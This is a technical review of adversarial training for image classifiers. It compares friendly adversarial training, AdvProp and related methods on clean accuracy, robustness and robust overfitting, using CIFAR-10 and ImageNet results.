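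Halving the radius weakens the push on all three inputs, including the safe one. This should make the data easier to fit, but it also weakens the training that keeps safe pictures safe out to the original radius. FAT with $\tau=0$ weakens the push only on the two inputs that the attack can flip. About two thirds of the total push then comes from the safe input, compared with about a fifth in standard training. Raising $\tau$ to 4 restores much of the push on the other two.

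At the same clean accuracy, FAT should therefore be more robust at the original radius than standard training with a smaller one, because it still uses the full radius for pictures the model classifies correctly under the full attack. The advantage should be small when the attack can make the model misclassify only a few training pictures, either because $\epsilon$ is small or because the network is large enough to resist the attack. If standard training with a well-chosen smaller radius does equally well, FAT's benefit comes from a weaker average attack, and checking each picture for its first mistake provides no further benefit.

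## How much clean accuracy do milder attacks gain, and under what conditions?

In published comparisons with standard adversarial training, friendly training adds one to three points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, and much more at radii where the standard method breaks down. Other work uses attacks only to raise clean accuracy, and usually gains less than a point on ImageNet.

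### Extra steps after the first mistake

Varying FAT's $\tau$, the number of PGD steps allowed after the first mistake, allows a direct comparison with standard adversarial training, because PGD-10-$\tau$ becomes plain PGD-10 at $\tau=10$. Zhang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every $\tau$ from 0 to 10, with five trials per value. They kept the other settings fixed, with 80 epochs, a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 0.007. They measured clean accuracy and accuracy under a single-step attack, PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, and the C&W attack.

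Clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about $\tau=2$ in both networks. On these measures, the remaining attack steps in standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. The team recommend a $\tau$ between 0 and 3, and note that the right range depends on the step size and $K$.

The levelling-off occurs partly because the steps are large relative to the radius. Two extra steps of 0.007 cover almost half of it, and five cover all of it. With smaller steps, the plateau would probably begin at a larger $\tau$.

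The plateau also depends on the attacks used in the test, most of which closely resemble the training attack. Pang and colleagues found that early stopping caused a loss of robustness that was detectable with AutoAttack but not with PGD-10.

### A larger training radius

The gain is largest when the training radius is large. Zhang's team trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255), using standard adversarial training and FAT with $\tau$ of 0, 1 and 3. The training attacks took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the training radius. The team tested all the models at a radius of 8/255 and also ran a PGD-20 test at 16/255.

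FAT had higher clean accuracy at every training radius, and its lead widened as the radius grew. Under standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the radius passed about 0.06. FAT continued to train well far beyond that point, but with $\tau=3$ its performance fell once the radius exceeded 0.09. At that radius, three extra steps amount to 0.027, nearly all of the usual 8/255, and the researchers suspect that cross-over mixture had returned. Clean accuracy was highest and robust accuracy lowest with $\tau=0$. Allowing one extra step ($\tau=1$) reduced clean accuracy a little and increased robust accuracy.

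The team found similar patterns with the small network, with attacks of up to 20 steps and with the TRADES loss. They also repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, where standard training failed above a radius of only about 0.03.

A training radius above the 8/255 test radius can be useful because it improves robustness at 16/255. FAT can reach such radii, but Ding's team also reached them with standard training by increasing the radius gradually. Zhang and colleagues' standard runs had no such warm-up, so their sweep overstates the gains that require stopping the attack at the first mistake.

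The C&W results weaken the case for very large radii. Above a training radius of about 0.075, neither standard nor friendly adversarial training did well under this attack, even where accuracy under PGD was still rising. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed the original attack to find the smallest change that causes an error. These experiments instead use PGD with a different loss, so that each step increases the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. Robey and colleagues recommend this goal for an attacker.

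Zhang's team attribute the drop to a mismatch between attacks. The two losses have different gradients, so they produce different altered images. A larger radius exposes the network to a wider range of PGD examples, and it learns to resist those but not the others. This is plausible, but it also means the rising PGD scores overstate these networks' robustness, because an attacker can choose either loss and the lower of the two scores is therefore the relevant one.

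### Results on wide networks

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used wide networks and raised $\tau$ during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at a radius of about 8/255. The basic method used a 32-layer network, and the other two used 34-layer networks.

| Loss | Test | Standard, trained at 8/255 | Friendly, trained at 8/255 | Friendly, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
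| Cross-entropy | Clean | 87.30 | 89.34 | 87.00 |
| | PGD-20 | 45.80 | 46.13 | 49.86 |
| | C&W | 46.80 | 46.82 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | Clean | 84.92 | 86.60 | 84.39 |
| | PGD-20 | 56.61 | 55.98 | 57.12 |
| | C&W | 54.47 | 54.29 | 54.36 |
| MART | Clean | 83.62 | 86.40 | 84.39 |
| | PGD-20 | 58.24 | 57.89 | 59.13 |
| | C&W | 53.67 | 52.28 | 52.85 |

At the same training radius, the friendly versions gained 2.0, 1.7 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy. With TRADES at $\beta=1$, which already favours clean accuracy, the gain was 1.3 points, from 88.64% to 89.94%. Doubling the friendly radius removed most or all of the clean gain but raised accuracy under PGD-20. The method can therefore favour either kind of accuracy, but these results do not show a large gain in both at once.

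Zhang's team took the figures for standard adversarial training from other work, so only a controlled re-test can separate the effect of the milder attack from that of differences in training recipe.

The mismatch between attacks is clearest for MART. Its friendly version at 16/255 was more accurate than the original on clean pictures and under PGD-20, but 0.8 points less accurate under C&W. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports that higher clean accuracy went with higher accuracy under PGD and lower accuracy under C&W in fast adversarial training, a family of methods that need less compute and are also abbreviated to FAT. The proposed reason is that sharper class boundaries make it harder to push a picture towards any wrong class, but give a clearer direction towards the easiest one.

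That account fits the MART comparison better than the radius sweep, where clean accuracy and C&W accuracy fell together. The effects in the 2026 work are also small. When two of its method's settings were changed, C&W accuracy stayed within 0.25 percentage points of 50.25%.

### Which pictures need the full attack?

*Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., April 2026) tests whether some of the images that get a mild attack in FAT need a strong one at all.

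The team trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They defined boundary pictures as those the model classifies correctly but an attack of 0.8/255 can flip. For these, they reduced the attack to that size or removed it, and they kept the full attack on the other correctly classified pictures. They also tried the reverse. They left misclassified pictures unaltered throughout.

Using a small attack on images near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy without badly damaging robustness. Doing the reverse badly damaged robustness. The threshold separating these images from the rest also mattered, and a suitable one improved both clean and robust accuracy.

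Wang's team conclude that fully attacked boundary pictures add noise, which complicates the decision boundary without helping the model generalise. A simpler explanation is that robustness may not change because there are few boundary pictures. In the same paper, an ordinary PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 82.92% on clean test pictures and 51.81% under PGD-10, so the full attack flips about 31 pictures in 100. If those flips are spread evenly across the radius, an attack a tenth as large flips about three. Changing how the model trains on 3% of the pictures would hardly move robust accuracy, even if they mattered as much as any others. A good control would weaken the attack on an equally small random group.

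This experiment supports only part of what FAT does. On boundary pictures, FAT with $\tau=0$ is nearly as gentle as the successful setting, although a single step of 0.007 is already more than twice 0.8/255. But FAT also weakens the attack on pictures that need a change of between 0.8/255 and 8/255 to fool the model, about 28% of pictures by the same estimate. Wang's team count these among the pictures that need the full attack. But their test weakened the attack much more than FAT does, because it cut the attack to 0.8/255 or nothing on that whole group, including the safest pictures, which FAT attacks in full. How far the attack can be weakened on the pictures in between remains an open question.

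The team built a training method, RAAT, on this finding. It uses the small attack wherever that attack is enough to cause an error, and the full attack elsewhere. Under the loss as written, pictures the model already misclassifies also get the small attack, which brings RAAT closer to FAT than the experiment was. RAAT also adds a consistency penalty. It crops or flips each picture in two different ways, attacks both versions and blends them. The penalty pushes the model's prediction on the blend towards the average of its predictions on the two unattacked versions, weighted as in the blend.

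On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for standard adversarial training in the same code. Each figure is an average of three runs. Cons-AT, an older method with a consistency penalty but no weakened attack, scored 83.42% and 47.72%. RAAT's lead over Cons-AT is about as large as the variation between runs, so most of its improvement over standard adversarial training could come from the consistency penalty. However, in the RAAT team's own ablation, each component improved both clean and robust accuracy.

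They also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method that averages the network's weights over training. With a slightly different 18-layer network, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. Standard PGD training with weight averaging had higher clean accuracy (83.50%) than ReBAT with or without RAAT, but only 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack.

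### Attacks that aim only at clean accuracy

Attacked images can be useful extra training data even for a model that will never be attacked. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on each clean image together with its attacked version and adds the two losses.

Unlike earlier mixed training, AdvProp gives attacked pictures their own batch normalisation layers and shares all other layers between attacked and clean pictures. Batch normalisation uses averages over a batch, and attacked pictures produce different internal values from clean ones, so averages over a mixture don't suit either kind. AdvProp discards the extra layers after training, so the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one and takes the same amount of compute to run.

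A preliminary experiment suggested that the order of training also matters. Training a mid-sized EfficientNet-B3 only on attacked ImageNet pictures gave 78.2% clean accuracy, against 81.7% for ordinary training. Finishing the training on clean pictures raised accuracy by 3.3 points to 81.5%, still slightly below ordinary training. For the larger EfficientNet-B7, the same procedure gave 84.8%, against 84.5% for ordinary training. With AdvProp, the B7 reached 85.2%.

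For ResNet-50, the original AdvProp paper reports a gain of 0.4 points over a baseline of 76.7%. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) later re-implemented the method and reports a gain of 0.8 points, from 76.2% to 77.0%. AdvProp helped more on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, reducing EfficientNet-B7's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 59.4% to 52.9%.

These gains do not make the deployed network robust to attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 at a radius of 16/255, with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures. The network reached 79.3% clean accuracy with the clean layers, 0.4 points above ordinary training. When it used the layers for attacked pictures, it withstood a 2,000-step PGD attack on 38.3% of pictures, but its clean accuracy was only 64.4%. The attack targeted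 a randomly chosen wrong class, so the 38.3% is not comparable with most other robustness figures in this field.

Getting the best accuracy on both clean and altered pictures requires knowing in advance which ones an attacker has altered. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes a network that uses separate layers only during training, then a single set for all pictures.

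Normalisation also accounts for part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Xie and Yuille started with a network trained only on attacked pictures, which had 62.3% clean accuracy, and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean pictures. Clean accuracy rose to 73%, closing about two thirds of the gap to ordinary training. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of a normally trained network on attacked pictures, the network had no robustness.

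*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) later found that clean and attacked pictures can share batch averages in the normalisation layers, as long as each kind has its own trainable scale and offset. Separate scales and offsets also work in networks whose normalisation does not use batches.

### AdvProp at equal cost

AdvProp is expensive. For each picture, its five-step attack needs five passes through the network, and training on the clean and attacked versions needs two more, where ordinary training needs one in total. Mei and colleagues therefore asked what AdvProp achieves for the same money, and cut its training from 105 epochs to 15. Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

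| Training | Cost | Clean accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 105 epochs | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4% |

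With equal training compute, AdvProp with a five-step attack had clean accuracy 9.4 points below ordinary training. With a one-step attack, which needs less compute per example, the gap was 2.3 points. Deeper networks made little difference to the five-step result, which was 9.2 points below ordinary training on a ResNet-101 and 9.3 on a ResNet-152.

Much of this loss probably comes from the short training rather than from the attacks, since a network trained for only 15 epochs would do poorly under most methods. With this much compute, more passes over clean data helped more than attacked copies did in this test. Judging whether AdvProp's extra 0.8 points justify seven times the compute would also require giving ordinary training the same sevenfold increase, perhaps by using a larger network.

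Fast AdvProp keeps the separate normalisation layers but attacks only 20% of the images, in one step, and reuses the gradients from the attack to update the network. It trains for 87 epochs and uses as much compute as ordinary training. It gained 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but only matched ordinary training on ResNet-101. The ResNet-50 gain also depends on two adjustments to the weighting of examples and gradients, without which accuracy fell back to 76.2%. Attacking half of the images lowered accuracy to 75.4%.

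An accuracy near 76% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. Some of that error cancels when two networks classify the same pictures, but differences of 0.3 points between single runs are still weak evidence. The improvement on corrupted pictures is larger and appeared in all three networks.

### Size, strength and data

Small networks benefit from weak attacks, while large networks can also benefit from strong ones. The clearest evidence comes from AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues tested at four attack radii on networks of eight sizes. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three of them.

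| Network | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (smallest) | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (largest) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the smallest network, the attack radius determines whether training on attacked pictures helps or harms accuracy. The largest network gains at every radius, and did even better, at 85.3%, with a radius of 6/255. This pattern is consistent with hard examples exceeding what a small network can fit. In Mei and colleagues' table, training with the one-step attack also gave higher accuracy than training with the five-step attack on clean pictures, though not on corrupted ones.

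A large network may gain clean accuracy from adversarial training without separate normalisation. Adversarial training with shared normalisation layers raised the B7 to 85.1% at a radius of 4/255 and 85.0% at 6/255. Earlier studies had always found a loss on ImageNet, but Xie's team note that they used weaker networks and a radius of 16/255. Size alone does not guarantee a gain, since adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 3.2 points and that of a ResNet-200 by 1.4. AdvProp instead raised their accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

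When the aim is robustness, a larger network may instead gain less from a milder attack, because it can fit more of the full-strength examples and so has less lost accuracy to recover. Zhang and colleagues gained about 0.7 points of clean accuracy by moving friendly TRADES and MART from 34-layer to 58-layer networks, but their results cannot test this because they did not train a 58-layer network with the standard methods.

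RAAT provides a rough test because Wang's team ran it and standard training with the same code, on two networks and three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table shows RAAT's change over standard training in percentage points.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide network, clean | Wide network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.77 | +1.20 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
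| CIFAR-100 | +1.97 | +0.63 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.45 | +0.81 | +1.53 | +1.30 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the gain in clean accuracy disappeared in the wide network. On Tiny-ImageNet it grew, perhaps because that dataset is still too hard for the wide network to fit under attack. The consistency penalty complicates this explanation, because on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Cons-AT reached exactly the same clean accuracy as RAAT without weakening any attack.

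A milder attack should therefore raise clean accuracy most when the network cannot fit the full attack's examples, because the radius is large, the network is small or the data is difficult. The critical radius differs between datasets, as the earlier failure on SVHN shows. For a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RAAT gains 0.05 points, far less than the two or three points in FAT's published tables. The methods differ, but so do the baselines, since Wang's team trained their own and Zhang's team took theirs from elsewhere.

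## Do milder attacks prevent robust overfitting?

Adversarial training usually leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through the run and then falls, although the model keeps improving on its training examples. FAT seems to avoid this while its attack stays mild, and to reduce it only slightly once the attack grows strong. The tests behind both findings use only PGD, and in them FAT's peak robustness is no higher than that of standard adversarial training.

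### How far robust accuracy falls

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robustness throughout the run. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling.

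The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table shows test accuracy under PGD, and the final accuracy is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Radius | Best epoch | End of training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

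The usual remedies for overfitting did not help much. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly during training, but it peaked lower and still fell afterwards. Wider networks were more robust at every stage but lost about as much from peak to end. Rice's team also tried penalising large weights, blanking out a patch of each training image (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup). With the best setting of each, a ResNet-18 finished with robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, whereas keeping the model from an earlier epoch gave 53.1%.

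### Stopping the run and stopping the attack

That last remedy is early stopping in its traditional sense. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robustness on them and kept the model from the best epoch. Choosing the epoch by its test score would have raised robustness by only 0.2 points, to 53.3%, so the benefit does not come from using the test set to select the model.

Rice's team also concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains of newer methods over plain PGD training. TRADES had reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, which people saw as a large advance on standard adversarial training, using a checkpoint from soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice's team ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Standard training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and the same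 20-step attack.

In the FAT paper, "early stopping" means ending PGD on an image soon after the model misclassifies it, not ending the training run early. Stopping the attack changes every model the run produces, and the run may still last its full 120 epochs, whereas stopping the run only selects one of those models and leaves the attack unchanged. A researcher can do either without the other. If one method is reported at its best epoch and the other at its last, the choice of epoch alone can create a gap of eight points on CIFAR-10, several times the usual difference between FAT and its baseline.

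### The case against hard examples

If robust overfitting comes from fitting examples that are too hard, a milder attack should reduce it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, make the most detailed case for this explanation. They average the loss of each attacked picture over all training epochs, giving $\bar L(x)$, and define its difficulty by rank:

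$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) < \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a random picture from the same set. The score is the share of pictures that are harder than $x$, with ties counted as half, so it is near 0 for the hardest pictures and near 1 for the easiest. The score depends little on the network. A picture's score differed by about 0.03 on average between a ResNet-18 and a wide network, whereas scores from two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. Many of the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures are ambiguous, and some have the wrong label.

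Liu's team then trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on subsets of 10,000 pictures, using PGD at 8/255. Robust test accuracy fell late in training with a random subset, but not with the 10,000 easiest pictures. With the 10,000 hardest, the network never got much above the 10% expected from guessing. Changing the optimiser did not help, even when it let the network fit those pictures better. Ordinary training on hard pictures still gave a usable classifier, so the failure depends on the attack as well as the pictures.

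They also trained on the whole training set and tracked the loss on groups of examples of different difficulty. The loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, while robust test accuracy was declining, the loss fell fastest on the harder groups.

This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a picture counts as hard if its loss stayed high for most of the run, so any large drop in its loss has to come late. The experiment with subsets avoids that problem, but a network that learns nothing useful from 10,000 ambiguous or mislabelled pictures alone might not be harmed by them among 40,000 others. When Liu's team added pictures in order of difficulty and kept the best epoch, adding pictures improved the model, even when they were the hardest ones. Hard pictures are apparently useful up to some point in the run.

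The paper also has a theory for linear models with more dimensions than training examples. Training on examples from classes that lie closer together gives a higher robust test error, and the difference grows with the radius of the test attack. The radius of the training attack doesn't affect this result, because an earlier step in the proof shows that training converges to the same weight direction at any radius that leaves the classes separable under attack. The theory therefore supports choosing easier examples, but gives no evidence for or against weaker training attacks.

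Liu and colleagues use their measure to explain why some existing methods overfit less. When they retrained IAAT, which adjusts the radius for each picture, the correlation between a picture's radius and its ease was 0.844, so harder pictures tended to get weaker attacks. Robust accuracy hardly declined. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces each label with a running average of the model's own predictions, also kept most of its robustness. It gave the hardest tenth of the pictures a weight of about 0.4, against nearly 1 for the easiest. GAIRAT gives hard pictures more weight, and Liu and colleagues count its weakness against other attacks as support for their view.

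One test of the idea used a fast form of adversarial training with one attack step per update. Weighting each picture by the probability that the model gave its correct label under attack raised a wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Softening the labels instead of reducing the weight of hard pictures raised it to 51.17%, a much larger gain.

### The case against easy ones

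In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18s at radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its own training radius. Robust accuracy fell during training only at large radii, where the attacked training pictures had a mixture of large and small losses. At small radii, nearly all of them had a small loss.

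To find out which part of the mixture causes robust overfitting, Yu's team removed each in turn at a radius of 8/255. Overfitting still occurred when they removed large-loss images around epoch 100, just before it normally begins, but not when they removed small-loss images from the start. They conclude that the cause is images that the attack no longer makes difficult.

Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), therefore keeps losses from getting too small. On CIFAR-10 the minimum is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct label. One version scales any smaller loss up to the minimum, so a picture with a loss of 0.15 counts ten times. The other shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss on small-loss pictures, and trains from there. The table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10.

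| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight shift | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling gives an almost perfectly flat curve under PGD-20, which on its own would suggest that it had eliminated robust overfitting, but the resulting model is far less robust than the baseline. The weight shift's gains persist under AutoAttack. However, earlier work had already found that shifting all the weights adversarially narrows the gap between training and test robustness, so the method's success is only partial evidence that small-loss images cause robust overfitting.

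### Can both explanations be right?

The two findings are largely compatible, because "hard" and "small-loss" are measured at different times. Liu's difficulty is an average over the whole run, while Yu's loss is the value at the moment of the update. A picture with a doubtful label can have a large loss for 100 epochs and a small one once the network has memorised it, so it can be hard by Liu's measure and still count as small-loss by Yu's late in training.

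Yu's own results suggest the same. Yu and colleagues separated pictures whose loss was already small before the first cut in the learning rate from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. They attribute this to the attack becoming too weak for the network on those pictures, but memorising hard pictures would produce the same result. Computing Liu's difficulty score for the second group would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

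If memorising the hardest pictures causes the decline, removing large-loss pictures at epoch 100 should have prevented it, but it did not. Perhaps the network went on to memorise pictures of medium difficulty, since even a random subset is enough to produce overfitting in Liu's experiments. That is a guess, and it would make the hard-example explanation less simple than Liu's team present it.

If Liu's account is right, FAT should help reduce robust overfitting, because it softens the examples that a full attack makes hardest to fit, much as IAAT does. Allowing more steps after the first mistake should then bring the overfitting back. If Yu's account is right, there is little reason to expect FAT to prevent robust overfitting. FAT lowers the large losses, whose removal made no difference in Yu's ablation, and leaves the small losses of safe pictures unchanged, whereas MLCAT does almost the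 reverse. FAT might still delay the decline, because a model that becomes robust more slowly takes longer to reach the point where the attack is too weak for it.

### Newer explanations

Researchers have not settled on a cause since then. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already attributed robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which give all the probability to one class. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest why such labels might do harm. Some features belong to several classes. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels. Wheels help the model tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the model's score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the model can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features found in cars alone, and this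 shift makes the model easier to fool.

To measure this, Wei's team computed how much each internal feature contributed to a class's score on attacked test pictures, and how similar these contributions were between classes. In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run, the similarity rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had dropped considerably by the end. With knowledge distillation, where a second network supplies softer labels, the similarity hardly changed and overfitting was milder. This evidence is largely correlational, but it is consistent with Liu's finding that softer labels help.

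Wei and colleagues also find, as Yu's team did, that overfitting is worse at 8/255 than at 2/255. Reducing the radius is one way to make an attack milder, but this finding doesn't show whether training with milder attacks preserves robustness at the original radius, which is what matters to a defender. A model that holds its accuracy at 2/255 may have little robustness at 8/255.

Other papers offer further explanations for robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to memorisation and to sharp loss landscapes, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply. It describes stopping training early and averaging the weights as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on training dynamics and on how complex a function robustness requires. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness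 in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a single remedy for robust overfitting, ordinary overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse of accuracy under PGD to almost zero when training with one-step attacks, and is a separate problem from the gradual decline discussed here.

### FAT from its best epoch to its last

The most direct test of FAT is in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, whose lead author also led the work on FAT. The team trained 32-layer wide networks on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with five random seeds, and selected the best epoch by test accuracy under PGD-20. They also ran a stronger attack, PGD+, which makes five attempts of 40 steps on each image. The table shows the medians.

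| Method | Epoch | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Standard | Last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| FAT | Best | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| FAT | Last | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |

Under PGD-20, FAT lost 4.5 points between its best and last epochs, slightly less than the 5.2 lost by standard training, and the two methods ended with about the same accuracy. Under PGD+, FAT lost only 0.3 points, but its best epoch was already about as weak as standard training's last one. Choosing the best epoch by PGD-20 may partly explain this weakness, since it favours models that resist that particular attack. However, standard training's best epoch was chosen the same way, and its accuracy fell by less than a point when the attack changed to PGD+.

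The original FAT results cover only the last epoch, by which point standard adversarial training has already overfitted. In the newer comparison, FAT is as robust as standard adversarial training at the last epoch, but at the best epoch it is 0.7 points less robust under PGD-20 and 5.1 points less robust under PGD+. FAT's clean accuracy is higher at both epochs, by 2.2 points at the last and 1.6 at the best.

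These runs are not a good test of a mild attack, though. The number of extra steps after a mistake, $\tau$, rose from 0 to 3 at epoch 40 and to 6 at epoch 70. Six extra steps can cross the whole radius, so for the last 50 epochs the attack could move any picture as far as the standard attack can.

Milder schedules led to less overfitting. On a ResNet-18, the same team compared final values of 2, 4 and 6 for $\tau$. The largest led to slight overfitting after robust accuracy had levelled off, while small values, of roughly 1 to 3, led to none. According to *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, FAT with a small $\tau$ becomes robust more slowly, so fewer training pictures become safe and they are less likely to crowd out the vulnerable ones. This explanation is closer to Yu's than to Liu's, since it attributes overfitting to the pictures that the model already handles well.

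Slow progress may also mean that a small $\tau$ only postpones overfitting. These runs lasted 100 epochs, and robustness may not have peaked by then, so any later decline would not show. Training for several hundred more epochs would test this. It is also unclear whether FAT's final robustness beats that of a standard run stopped at the right epoch, a remedy that takes less compute.

The literature appears to have no comparison of FAT's best and last epochs under AutoAttack with $\tau$ kept small. Such a comparison matters because loss scaling in MLCAT shows that a flat PGD curve can be badly misleading. For now, the claim that friendly attacks prevent robust overfitting rests on PGD results from a team with a stake in the method.

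### When a weaker attack gives more robustness

FAT does not raise peak robustness in these tests, but weakening the training attack does in some settings. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the object itself, for instance by covering part of it or blurring it. When training examples are scarce, adversarial training against such attacks can leave a model less robust than ordinary training does.

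They prove it for a linear classifier with two classes. Only the first of $d$ input values carries the signal, and it equals $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other. The remaining values are random noise. The attack can change only the first value, by at most $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ in training. With fewer than $d-1$ examples, training finds weights proportional to

$$\big[\; r - 2\epsilon_{\text{train}},\;\; 2\gamma\, v \;\big]$$

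The first entry is the weight on the signal. The vector $v$ has length 1 and points in the direction that best separates the training examples by their noise, and $\gamma$ is the margin it achieves. Neither depends on the attack. If $r=12$, raising the training radius from 0 to 4.5 cuts the first entry from 12 to 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The classifier then relies much more on accidental patterns in the noise that don't help on new data. It becomes less sensitive to the attack but makes so many more ordinary errors that its robust error rises. In this model, a larger training radius always increases the robust error for any test radius below $r/2$.

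Experiments on photographs gave similar results. With 20 training pictures of land birds and water birds, larger training attacks led to more errors under attack, whether the attacker blurred the bird or changed the lighting. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, with a 2 × 2 black square as the attack, adversarial training also did worse than ordinary training. Searching more thoroughly for the worst position of the square made the trained model less robust. This effect is distinct from robust overfitting, in which an earlier epoch is better, because early stopping did not remove it.

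The result may not carry over to the usual CIFAR-10 experiments, which differ in both conditions. They use all 50,000 training pictures, and Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training helps once there is enough data, even against the black square. The usual attack also spreads changes of up to 8/255 over the whole picture and leaves the object recognisable, so it need not act mainly on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues describe adversarial training as far more robust than ordinary training against such attacks. They also weakened the attack for every picture, by using either a smaller radius or a less thorough search. They did not test FAT's stopping rule, which weakens the attack only where it succeeds.

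## Do the gains remain when both methods are trained alike?

When friendly and standard adversarial training use the same training recipe, the friendly version still has higher clean accuracy but loses about two points of robustness under AutoAttack. Whether that is a good trade is harder to say, because standard training can also gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. A fair comparison would measure the robustness of models with equal clean accuracy.

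### The baselines behind FAT's main results

In Zhang and colleagues' main results, friendly adversarial training (FAT) had two percentage points more clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, and the FAT version of TRADES had 1.7 points more than TRADES. Under the PGD-20 attack, the differences were less than a point. The team trained only the friendly versions and took the other figures from earlier papers.

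Zhang's team took the standard baseline from the 2019 paper on DAT, but its figures are older. They are the same as those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 for clean images, a single-step attack and PGD-20. The table compares the training recipes, mostly using settings that Pang and colleagues collected from papers and code.

| | Standard | FAT | TRADES | FAT for TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
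| Source of the figures | Earlier paper | New runs, median of five | Earlier paper | New runs, median of three |
| Epochs | 200 | 120 | 76 | 85 |
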